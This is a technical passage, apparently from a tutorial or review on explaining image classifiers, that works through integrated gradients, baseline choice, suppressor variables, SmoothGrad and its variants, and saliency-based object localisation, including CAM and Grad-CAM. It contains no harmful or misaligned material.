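IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated network with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average derivative is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole score. The method gives each of the two redundant pixels an attribution of 0.5. The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

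The three methods can disagree even about signs. In the three-pixel network used earlier, the image (1, 1, 3) has a score of 2 and the zero image has a score of 0:

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | −1 | 1 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 6 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 2 |

Unit h₂ switches on three quarters of the way along the path. The derivative for the third pixel is −1 before that point and +1 after it. The gradient at the endpoint reflects only the last quarter of the path, whereas integrated gradients averages over the whole path and gives 3 × (−0.75 + 0.25) = −1.5. Setting the third pixel to zero raises the score from 2 to 3, so the pixel was lowering the score. Gradient times input gives the pixel the wrong sign, and its values add up to four times the actual score.

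In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of its correct value, and they recommend checking this for each image. In the saturated network, 20 evenly spaced points ending at the input give a total of 0.9 instead of 1, and 300 points give 0.993. An attribution map therefore requires 20 to 300 gradient computations, compared with one for a saliency map.

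The axioms used to justify integrated gradients rule out some bad methods, but they don't determine a unique division of the score. Given completeness and a few other requirements, the attribution has to come from integrating gradients along some path, and the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable pixels equally. But averaging over several paths can satisfy the same requirements and give a different answer. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole score to x₁. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the features from baseline to input, attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

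### The choice of baseline

An attribution measures a pixel's contribution to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, so it depends on the baseline. In the saturated network at x = 2, a baseline of −1 gives the pixel an attribution of 2, a baseline of 0 gives 1, and a baseline of 1 gives 0.

Like gradient times input, integrated gradients always gives zero to a pixel that equals its baseline value, a problem the plain gradient doesn't have. The black baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues use for images causes this for black pixels, and a white baseline causes it for white pixels instead.

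The map can also depend on whether the baseline is defined as an image or as the number zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that compute the same function, except that one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient gives the same map for both, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give different maps, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The integrated-gradients maps match again when the baseline is a black image in both networks.

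Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the second condition. They wrote the first condition for outputs between 0 and 1. A class score isn't limited to that range, and its value for a black image may be far from zero. If it is, the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, rather than to the input's score itself.

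The dependence on a baseline can be useful if the baseline matches the question being asked. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) on a network that estimates global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of zero, one can ask why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and the attributions spread over the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, one can ask what made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and the attributions highlight land and the midlatitude oceans.

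### A comparison with known answers

For photographs, nobody knows the true sensitivities or contributions. Higgs and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables whose equations are known. They trained a small ReLU network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They then computed a reference for each kind of explanation from the equations alone: the true derivatives, the derivatives multiplied by the state, and the derivatives integrated along a path from a baseline.

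The explanation methods fell into three groups that matched these references. Magnitudes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference for all but one method, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. With signs included, plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with gradient times input and related methods (−0.08 to 0.02), and ignoring signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. A gradient map can therefore look wrong merely because someone judges it as an attribution.

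The network's gradients also agreed least with the true derivatives in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well even when its gradients are wrong. This was a regression network with three inputs, so the exact correlations probably don't apply to image classifiers, but the distinction between the three kinds of explanation still applies because it follows from their definitions.

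### Pixels that cancel noise

A large gradient can also fall on a pixel that is unrelated to the class. Suppose z is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and η is a distractor, meaning variation that has nothing to do with the class. Two pixels record

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

For instance, x₁ might be a pixel on the object and x₂ a pixel in the background, with η as the brightness of the lighting. The score x₁ − x₂ equals z, so it classifies every image correctly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the two pixels are equally bright in the saliency map, although a classifier that used only x₂ would do no better than chance. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

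*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from work by Haufe and colleagues (2014) on interpreting linear models. The uninformative background pixel can even be brighter on the map than the other pixel. If it records the lighting at half strength, so that x₂ = 0.5η, the best score is x₁ − 2x₂, which makes the background pixel twice as bright.

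Kindermans and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that the weights of a linear model don't show the signal it detects, because the weights mainly serve to cancel the distractor. If the distractor changes direction while the signal stays the same, the weights must change direction too.

Haufe and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which gives each input's covariance with the score. In the example, the result is (1, 0), so the background pixel gets a value of zero. The brain-imaging study *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this correction because a decoder's raw weights are often nonzero for brain sources that carry no relevant signal and only help cancel correlated noise. Kindermans and colleagues' PatternNet extends the idea to deep networks by estimating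 a signal direction for each neuron.

The obvious reply is that the network does use x₂. If z = −1 and η = 3, then x = (2, 3) and the score is −1, which is correct. Setting x₂ to zero changes the score to 2, and the network picks the wrong class. Wilming and colleagues found that pixel flipping and permutation importance, which measure how much worse a model does without a feature's information, also assign importance to x₂. They count this against the two methods because they define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target.

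That definition concerns the data, whereas the gradient describes the model. A large gradient on x₂ describes the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the background helps to tell the classes apart in the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that changing a suppressor to get a different prediction, based on such an explanation, may have no effect on the real outcome.

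The distinction also matters for finding faults in a network. A bright patch in the background may be a watermark that accompanies one class, which would make the network unreliable on new images, or it may be a suppressor that improves the network's accuracy. Wilming and colleagues note that explanation methods don't distinguish the two. Training a small classifier on the patch alone would help tell them apart, since only a watermark predicts the class by itself.

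It is unclear how much of a typical saliency map comes from suppressors. The proofs concern a linear problem with two features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark by the same group, found that many popular methods perform poorly, but it also used linear data and left non-linear cases to future work.

### Adding the same function to every score

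The last problem concerns the choice of the class score itself. Let g(I) be any function of the image, and add it to the score of every class. The posterior becomes

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g)

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score S_c leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image x, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels. But the gradient of each score becomes ∇S_c + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single class score is not, on its own, evidence of how a network classifies images.

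In the two-class version of the three-pixel network, the scores at (1, 1, 1) are 2 and 1, and their gradients are (6, −3, −1) and (0, 0, 1). Adding 10x₂ to both scores changes them to 12 and 11, and the first class keeps its posterior of 0.73. The gradients become (6, 7, −1) and (0, 10, 1), so the second pixel is now the brightest for both classes. Subtracting the first class's score from both scores instead makes that class score zero for every image, so its saliency map is always black, but the network still classifies every image as it did before.

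*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a large ImageNet classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on class scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the predicted class, while those based on posteriors didn't change. The heatmaps were for the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels, but the algebra is the same for both.

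That network was altered on purpose, but ordinary training does not directly constrain g, because the usual loss depends only on the posteriors. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could in principle end with the same posteriors but very different score gradients. Yet saliency maps from ordinary networks usually look sensible, which needs explaining.

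Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that exp(S_c) behaves like a rough model of how likely an image is among images of class c. On this view, the input gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, though not necessarily easier to tell from other classes. They tested this idea with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version with an extra term that improved the implicit model, another with a term that made it worse, and a third with a penalty on large gradients.

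In a test that removes the pixels ranked least important, the gradients of the first and third versions did best and those of the second did worst. More surprisingly, the first and third versions' gradients also identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This fits the idea that gradients carry information about images in general as well as about one network's decisions. However, the third version was never trained to model images, so smoother gradients may explain part of the result. Srinivas and Fleuret call the implicit model only a possible cause.

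Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation at all, but the alternatives have weaknesses too. The gradient of the posterior probability doesn't change when the same function of the input is added to every class score, but it shrinks as the network becomes confident. They also show that the gradient of the loss can change drastically when the loss itself hardly changes. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by up to 10.

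The difference S_c − S_d between two class scores is a better choice for many purposes, because g cancels and the gradient doesn't shrink as confidence rises, but it requires choosing a second class d. Subtracting the mean of all the class scores from S_c also removes g and avoids that choice, but every other class then affects the map, as it does with the posterior.

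## Reducing noise by averaging over crops and noisy copies

A saliency map made from a single input gradient usually looks grainy. Bright pixels are scattered over the object and its background, often next to dark ones, and the map marks the object only roughly. Averaging the gradients for several slightly different versions of the photograph removes some of this grain. The 2013 paper already did this with crops of the photograph, and SmoothGrad does it with noisy copies.

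### Averaging over ten crops

Simonyan and colleagues computed a saliency map for each of ten cropped and mirrored sub-images of a photograph, then averaged the ten maps. In the caption under the resulting maps, they mention only a single back-propagation pass. That is probably the count for one sub-image, in which case each averaged map in the figure took ten passes.

The ten sub-images come from the way an earlier network classified its test images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained on random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256. At test time they averaged the network's predictions over the four corner patches, the central patch and the mirror images of these five. The 2013 paper doesn't give its crop sizes or explain how it lined up the maps. With Krizhevsky's sizes, the procedure would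 be:

1. Compute a map for each of the ten crops.
2. Flip the maps of the mirrored crops back.
3. Place each map at its crop's position in an empty 256-by-256 array.
4. Add up the ten arrays and divide.

Steps 2 and 3 matter because the same pixel has different coordinates in different crops. For example, a pixel in row 100, column 60 of the image (counting from zero) has the same coordinates in the top-left crop, but it is in row 68, column 28 of the bottom-right crop and row 100, column 163 of the mirrored top-left crop. Averaging the maps without realigning them would spread one pixel's saliency over several places.

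The crops don't cover the image evenly. All ten maps include the central 192 by 192 pixels, which make up 56% of the image. In the surrounding 32-pixel border the count drops to six and then four, and to two at the extreme corners. Dividing every pixel's total by ten therefore darkens the border. A corner pixel ends up a fifth as bright as a central one with the same saliency, which could falsely suggest that the network ignores the edges of photographs. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of maps that cover it removes this effect.

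### Magnitudes or signed gradients

A 2013 saliency map holds magnitudes, so averaging ten such maps means taking absolute values before averaging. Another option is to average the signed gradients and then take absolute values, which treats noise very differently.

Suppose a pixel has no real effect on the score, and its derivative in each crop is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The absolute value of each derivative is then σ√(2/π) on average, or about 0.80σ. Averaging the absolute values over ten crops gives a value close to 0.80σ, so the background becomes more even but no darker. If the ten signed derivatives are averaged before taking the absolute value, the standard deviation falls to σ/√10, about 0.32σ, and the absolute value is about 0.25σ on average.

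The lower floor makes real effects easier to see. If another pixel has a true derivative of σ plus the same noise, it appears about 1.5 times as bright as the background when magnitudes are averaged (1.17σ against 0.80σ), and four times as bright when signed derivatives are averaged. Taking the largest magnitude over three colour channels raises the 0.80σ floor to about 1.33σ if the noise in the channels is independent, because the maximum always comes from the noisiest channel.

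Averaging signed gradients cancels real effects whose sign varies between crops, as well as noise. A pixel with a derivative of +1 in five crops and −1 in the other five gets a value of zero, although the score depends on it in every crop. Averaging magnitudes gives it a value of 1. Averaging signed gradients also makes the corners look brighter than the centre, because dividing by the number of covering maps leaves a noise floor of 0.56σ in the extreme corners, where only two maps overlap.

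These figures assume independent noise, and overlapping crops don't provide it. Any two of the five crop positions share at least 73% of their pixels. A convolutional layer that moves its filter two pixels at a time also computes the same values after a shift of 16 or 32 pixels, except near the crop's edges. Many of the same early ReLUs therefore switch on in every crop, and much of the noise is likely to repeat. If the noise in any two maps has correlation ρ, the spread of the average of n maps is

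σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With ρ = 0.5 and ten maps, this is 0.74σ, which leaves a floor of 0.59σ instead of 0.25σ. Adding more maps with the same correlation would hardly help, since the floor can't fall below 0.56σ. The mirrored crops probably reduce the noise more than the shifted ones, because the network's filters are not mirrored along with the photograph.

### SmoothGrad

Adding random noise to the photograph produces as many different versions as one likes, all of them already aligned. *SmoothGrad* averages their gradients:

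M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M_c(x + ε_k), with ε_k drawn from N(0, σ_p²)

Here M_c is the signed gradient of the class score, n is the number of noisy copies, and σ_p is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. If the absolute value is used, it is taken after averaging. The same averaging works with other gradient-based methods, such as guided backpropagation, in place of M_c.

The SmoothGrad paper recommends a σ_p of 10–20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. For pixel values from 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of about 26 to 51, enough to make the copies visibly speckled. The maps changed little beyond 50 copies, which fits the arithmetic above, since with independent noise the floor is 0.25σ after 10 copies, 0.11σ after 50 and 0.08σ after 100. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still used 10% noise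 and 50 copies.

In a visual comparison on 200 random images, the SmoothGrad paper judged its maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background, which the paper could not explain. The comparison doesn't establish that the smoother maps are more faithful. An observer who can see the object will tend to prefer a map that outlines it, whether or not the network uses the outline. The best noise level also varied from image to image, so a user could adjust it until the map looks right.

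### What noise averaging estimates

The average of the derivatives of several functions is the derivative of their average. As n grows, SmoothGrad therefore approaches the exact gradient of a smoothed score,

S̃_c(x) = the average of S_c(x + ε) over all noise ε

This is true only for averages of signed gradients. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) accordingly groups noise averaging with methods that explain a smooth surrogate for the network.

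In the three-pixel network used earlier, the average can be worked out without sampling. At (1, 1, 1) the ReLU inputs are 1, −1 and 1. Adding noise with σ_p = 0.5 to every pixel switches the units on with probabilities of 0.81, 0.08 and 0.98. Weighting each unit's contribution by its probability gives

3 × 0.81 × (2, −1, 0) + 2 × 0.08 × (0, 1, 1) − 0.98 × (0, 0, 1) ≈ (4.9, −2.3, −0.8)

The plain gradient is (6, −3, −1). Unit h₂ is off at this image, but it has a small influence on the averaged map because some of the noisy copies switch it on. Averaging over the noisy copies turns each unit's on/off switch into a gradual one. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) proposes softening the switches directly with a formula, which avoids the repeated noisy passes.

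Averaging over noisy copies can also give a saturated pixel a nonzero saliency value. For example, the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of zero at x = 2. With σ_p = 1, about 16% of noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. The pixel is no longer black on the map, but its saliency value depends on the noise level and doesn't measure the pixel's contribution to the score.

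Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, analysed the method with a Taylor expansion. For a large number of copies, they found that

M̂_c(x) ≈ M_c(x) + (σ_p²/2) Σ_m ∂²M_c/∂x_m² + further even-order terms

For example, the gradient of the score x³ is zero at x = 0, but SmoothGrad gives 3σ_p². Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad doesn't make the gradient smooth, because the result is the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, with no separate term for smoothing.

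This conclusion is hard to accept, because the series is the Taylor expansion of a Gaussian blur. For example, the ripple 0.001 × sin(10,000x) has a derivative of 10 at x = 0. Summing the series multiplies that derivative by exp(−(10,000σ_p)²/2), which reduces it to 6.1 when σ_p = 0.0001 and to 1.4 when σ_p = 0.0002. SmoothGrad therefore smooths the gradient in the usual sense, removing rapid variation and leaving slow variation almost unchanged.

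The expansion also requires a score that can be differentiated many times. In a ReLU network the higher derivatives are zero except at the corners, where they don't exist, so the formula taken literally implies that SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient, which the saturated example contradicts. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth and point to proofs that a network can closely approximate any smooth function. But a ReLU network that approximates a smooth function still lacks that function's higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues also couldn't test the formula directly, because computing all the higher derivatives is infeasible.

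The noise level can also change how pixels rank. A second pixel with a constant derivative of 5 would rank below the ripple pixel at σ_p = 0.0001 and above it at σ_p = 0.0002. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) similarly proves that maps from SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages squared gradients, can contradict one another when the settings change. The paper warns against searching for settings that give the expected explanation. Computing maps at several noise levels would at least show which bright regions depend on the noise level.

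### Variants of SmoothGrad

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of their gradients instead of the mean, as *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes. Seo and colleagues point out that VarGrad doesn't depend on the gradient itself. For example, the linear score 5x₁ + x₂ has the same gradient at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad gives (5, 1) and VarGrad gives (0, 0). A VarGrad map marks pixels whose derivative varies across the noisy copies, even if that derivative is small at the original image.

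SmoothGrad-Squared, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists as SquareGrad, averages the squared derivatives. This average equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so a pixel can be bright because its derivative is large or because it fluctuates. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad add noise to the network's weights, so they average over many slightly different networks. The result describes the trained network only to the extent that these networks behave like it.

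### Where the noise comes from

The SmoothGrad paper suggests that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look the same. It illustrates this by following the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along a short path from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy. The photograph and the copy look identical, and the network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives changed a lot. If these changes are meaningless, a local average describes the network better than the gradient at one point. However, the example covers only one pixel and uses much weaker noise than the paper recommends for making maps.

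Depth could cause a network's gradient to fluctuate sharply between similar inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 units per layer, computing the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

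They explain this by counting paths through the network. They assume that each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. A path through L layers that is active for one input then has a 1/2^L chance of being active for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. In networks with both skip connections and batch normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

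This analysis is for randomly initialised networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. The assumption about shared units also suits two unrelated images better than two nearly identical copies of one photograph, which would activate mostly the same units. So the 1/2^L rate can't be applied directly to SmoothGrad's noisy copies, although the experiment with evenly spaced inputs shows that gradients at nearby inputs can differ greatly in a deep network.

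Some of the noise in a saliency map is a regular pattern caused by the network's pooling and stride. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves over an image two pixels at a time. The gradient of its summed output is 1 at three pixels of every 2-by-2 block and −1 at the fourth. Averaging over noisy copies of the image doesn't remove this pattern, because the gradient of a linear layer is the same for every input. Averaging over Krizhevsky's crops doesn't remove it either, because their positions differ by even numbers of pixels and the pattern lands in the same place each time. The mirrored crops shift the pattern by one column, so averaging the signed gradients turns it into horizontal stripes.

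Max pooling also adds noise to the gradient, because it passes the gradient back to only one position in each neighbourhood. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that rapid pixel-to-pixel variation in the gradient increased sharply at each max-pooling layer, and that networks with average pooling had much less of it. Averaging over noisy copies should reduce this variation where two positions have nearly equal values, because the noise changes which one is the maximum.

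**Irrelevant features.** Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argue that the noise arises because the network passes irrelevant features forward. A ReLU passes any positive value, even one unrelated to the class, and every active path contributes to the gradient. They occluded activations for the object or the background in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Over 100 correctly classified images, removing object activations reduced the correct class's lead more than removing background ones. Yet when they inspected the feature maps by eye, both kinds seemed to be kept about equally often. They left measuring this to later work.

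Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks the returning signal R at any unit with activation a unless a × R exceeds a threshold. In the three-pixel network, the products are 3, 0 and −1, so a threshold of zero passes only the first signal, as guided backpropagation does. Higher thresholds pass signals through fewer units and produce sparser maps. On photographs of a cabbage butterfly, moderate thresholds kept the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass, while very high ones kept mainly the spots on its wings. Like guided backpropagation, RectGrad does not compute a derivative of the score.

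Noisy saliency maps may also be accurate, because the network may really depend on scattered pixels, as the SmoothGrad paper acknowledges. Kim and colleagues tried to refute this by replacing the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values. The patch carried no information about the class, and training on these images left the network about as accurate as before. Its saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch, so Kim and colleagues concluded that such maps can be inaccurate.

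However, a map can mark an uninformative pixel and still describe the network correctly, as with the noise-cancelling pixels described earlier. This network had not learned to ignore the patch completely. If some of the noise in ordinary maps has the same cause, removing it makes the maps easier to read but hides a real property of the network.

These explanations of the noise are compatible, but averaging addresses only some of the causes. It suppresses derivatives that change between copies, but not background features that pass through the ReLUs in every copy. The SmoothGrad paper says the method may work for reasons other than the one the paper proposes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

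### Training for smoother gradients

Adding noise to the training images can also reduce the grain. The SmoothGrad paper reports that this made the maps sharper, and that combining it with averaging over noisy copies at test time gave the most coherent maps. However, the maps then explain a differently trained network, so this approach can't clean up the maps of a network already in use.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to raise its loss as much as possible within a set limit. On two of their datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the alteration could change each value by up to 0.1. Their reason for expecting steadier maps comes from a one-layer model with score H(w · x). When the image changes from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

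max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

The map is therefore stable if the activation function H curves gently and the weights are small. A ReLU has a corner, where H″ doesn't exist, so the bound illustrates the idea but doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

They compared three versions of each network. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training plus a smoothing block near the input. The block blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights and adds the result to the original feature maps. Bhusal and colleagues measured the plain-gradient maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly. Each cell below gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order:

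| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

The Gini index measures how far a map concentrates its values on a few pixels. It is 0 if all the pixels are equal and close to 1 if only one is nonzero, and the three-pixel map (6, 3, 1) scores 0.33. Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two datasets of small images but barely sparser on ImageNette, where the limit on alterations was only 1/255. The maps from adversarially trained networks also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, and the smoothing block reduced the change further.

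Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and takes the largest value among nearby images with the same predicted class. Lower is better, and adversarial training made it worse on all three datasets. Part of this may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its output steady. Smaller changes in the scores shrink the denominator, which raises the ratio even if the map is no less stable than before.

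Bhusal and colleagues say the smoothing block restores this stability, but the improvement varies by dataset. The block reversed most of the deterioration on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, where the value fell only from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for ordinary training. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter brought the value below that of ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST (10.01) and ImageNette (2.55), but not on CIFAR-10.

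Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the small images. On ImageNette it fell by 25.5 points with adversarial training and by nearly 30 with smoothing. Few people would accept that loss for a cleaner map, though some might accept it for the added resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on maliciously altered images rose from 4.8% to about 54%.

In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 images on a five-point scale, without knowing which network had produced them. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version the most comprehensible. Several praised it for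 matching the object better, which suggests that they judged the maps partly by which areas of the image they expected the network to use. The study didn't test whether the maps helped the students predict what the network would do.

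## Using a saliency map to locate an object

If someone has drawn a box around the object in a photograph, one can measure how well a saliency map marks the object rather than judge by eye. Simonyan and colleagues did this by converting their maps into boxes and entering them in the ILSVRC-2013 localisation challenge. Their method was weakly supervised, meaning that the training data did not include object positions.

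### From a map to a box

The simplest method is to keep the pixels above some saliency threshold and draw a box around them. Simonyan and colleagues expected this to miss much of the object, because the map may mark only its most distinctive part. For example, a network might recognise a dog mainly by its face, so small changes to the body would hardly affect the score.

A predicted box is usually judged by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of at least 0.5 counts as correct. If the dog fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels and the map marks only its face, in a box of 40 by 40, the IoU is 1,600/10,000 = 0.16. A lower saliency threshold would include more of the body, but in a grainy map it would also include bright specks from the background.

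Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the map only to pick out sample pixels, called seeds, for the colours of the object and the background. They left the outline to GraphCut, a segmentation method by Boykov and Jolly (2001). The steps are:

1. Compute the saliency map for one predicted class.
2. Fit a foreground colour model to the pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency.
3. Fit a background colour model to the pixels below the 30% quantile.
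4. Use GraphCut to label every pixel as foreground or background.
5. Keep the largest connected foreground region.
6. Draw the tightest box around it.

They repeated this for each of the network's top five classes. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 2,509 pixels seed the foreground model and 15,053 seed the background model. The other 32,614 pixels, 65% of the image, seed neither model.

Each colour model is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, so one model can cover both brown fur and a black nose. GraphCut looks for the labelling with the lowest total cost. In its standard form, the cost is

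Σ_i −log p(colour of i | label of i) + Σ B_ij over neighbouring pixels i and j with different labels

The penalty B_ij is large if the two pixels have similar colours and small if there is a colour edge between them. Suppose a pixel on the dog's back has a probability density of 0.02 under the foreground model and 0.005 under the background model. The negative log densities are 3.9 and 5.3, so colour alone favours the foreground by 1.4. But if all four neighbours are background and each penalty is 0.5, the foreground label adds 2 in penalties, which exceeds 1.4, so the pixel becomes background. The penalties remove isolated specks and tend to place the outline along colour edges.

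The mask includes the dog's body because the body is similar in colour to the face. The method is likely to fail on a person whose clothes don't match their face, or on a green frog among leaves. The fixed quantiles also cause errors for very small and very large objects. If an object covers 2,000 pixels, at least 509 of the foreground seeds must lie outside it. If it covers 80% of the image, at least 5,018 of the background seeds must lie on it.

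### The ILSVRC-2013 result

Simonyan and colleagues' method had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4% on the test set. An image counts as an error unless one of the five predictions has both the right class and a correct box. The challenge winner reached 29.9% with a method trained on box annotations. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) identifies this method as OverFeat. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the previous year was fully supervised but used older techniques (part-based models and Fisher vectors), and had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

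A network trained without bounding boxes beat a method trained with them, which is impressive, but part of the improvement may come from better classification, because the 46.4% error rate includes both classification and localisation errors. The network described in the 2013 paper had a top-5 classification error of 17.7%. If the challenge entry had the same rate, its box was wrong for about 35% of the correctly classified images, since (46.4 − 17.7)/82.3 ≈ 0.35.

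The result is even weaker evidence about the saliency map by itself, because GraphCut also helps locate the object. The map only has to put enough seeds in roughly the right places. Simonyan and colleagues don't report the error for thresholding alone, or for GraphCut with seeds from the centre of the image. The centre is a strong guess because photographers tend to put the subject there. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) tested a baseline that ignores the image and always marks a blob in the middle. With the best box size, it gave a correct box for 52.5% of ImageNet images, compared with the estimate above of about 65% for the 2013 method.

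### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Zhou and colleagues replaced the gradient with class activation mapping (CAM), which uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. They removed the network's fully connected layers, averaged each feature map over all positions, and computed the class scores directly from these averages. Leaving out constants, the score is

S_c = Σ_k w_k Σ_xy f_k(x, y) = Σ_xy M_c(x, y), where M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

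Here f_k is the k-th feature map and w_k is its weight for class c. The array M_c is the class activation map, and its values add up to the class score. For example, suppose a 2-by-2 grid has two feature maps with weights 3 and −1. The first map has a 4 at the top left, the second has a 2 at both positions on the right, and all other entries are 0. Then M_c is 12 at the top left, −2 at both positions on the right and 0 at the bottom left, which gives a class score of 8.

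Zhou and colleagues enlarged the class activation map (CAM) to the size of the image, kept the region above 20% of the maximum, and drew a box around its largest connected part. Their maps were blurry because their resolution was at most 14 by 14, but they formed solid blobs and needed no colour segmentation. The main drawback of CAM is that most networks have to be modified and retrained, which typically raised the classification error by one or two percentage points.

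Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over all positions to get a weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

A_k is the k-th feature map, Z is the number of positions in it, and L_c is the resulting map. For a network with CAM's architecture, α_k is proportional to w_k, so the two methods agree apart from the ReLU. The gradient determines only the weight of each feature map, and the spatial detail comes from the activations. This may be why L_c is much less grainy than an input gradient.

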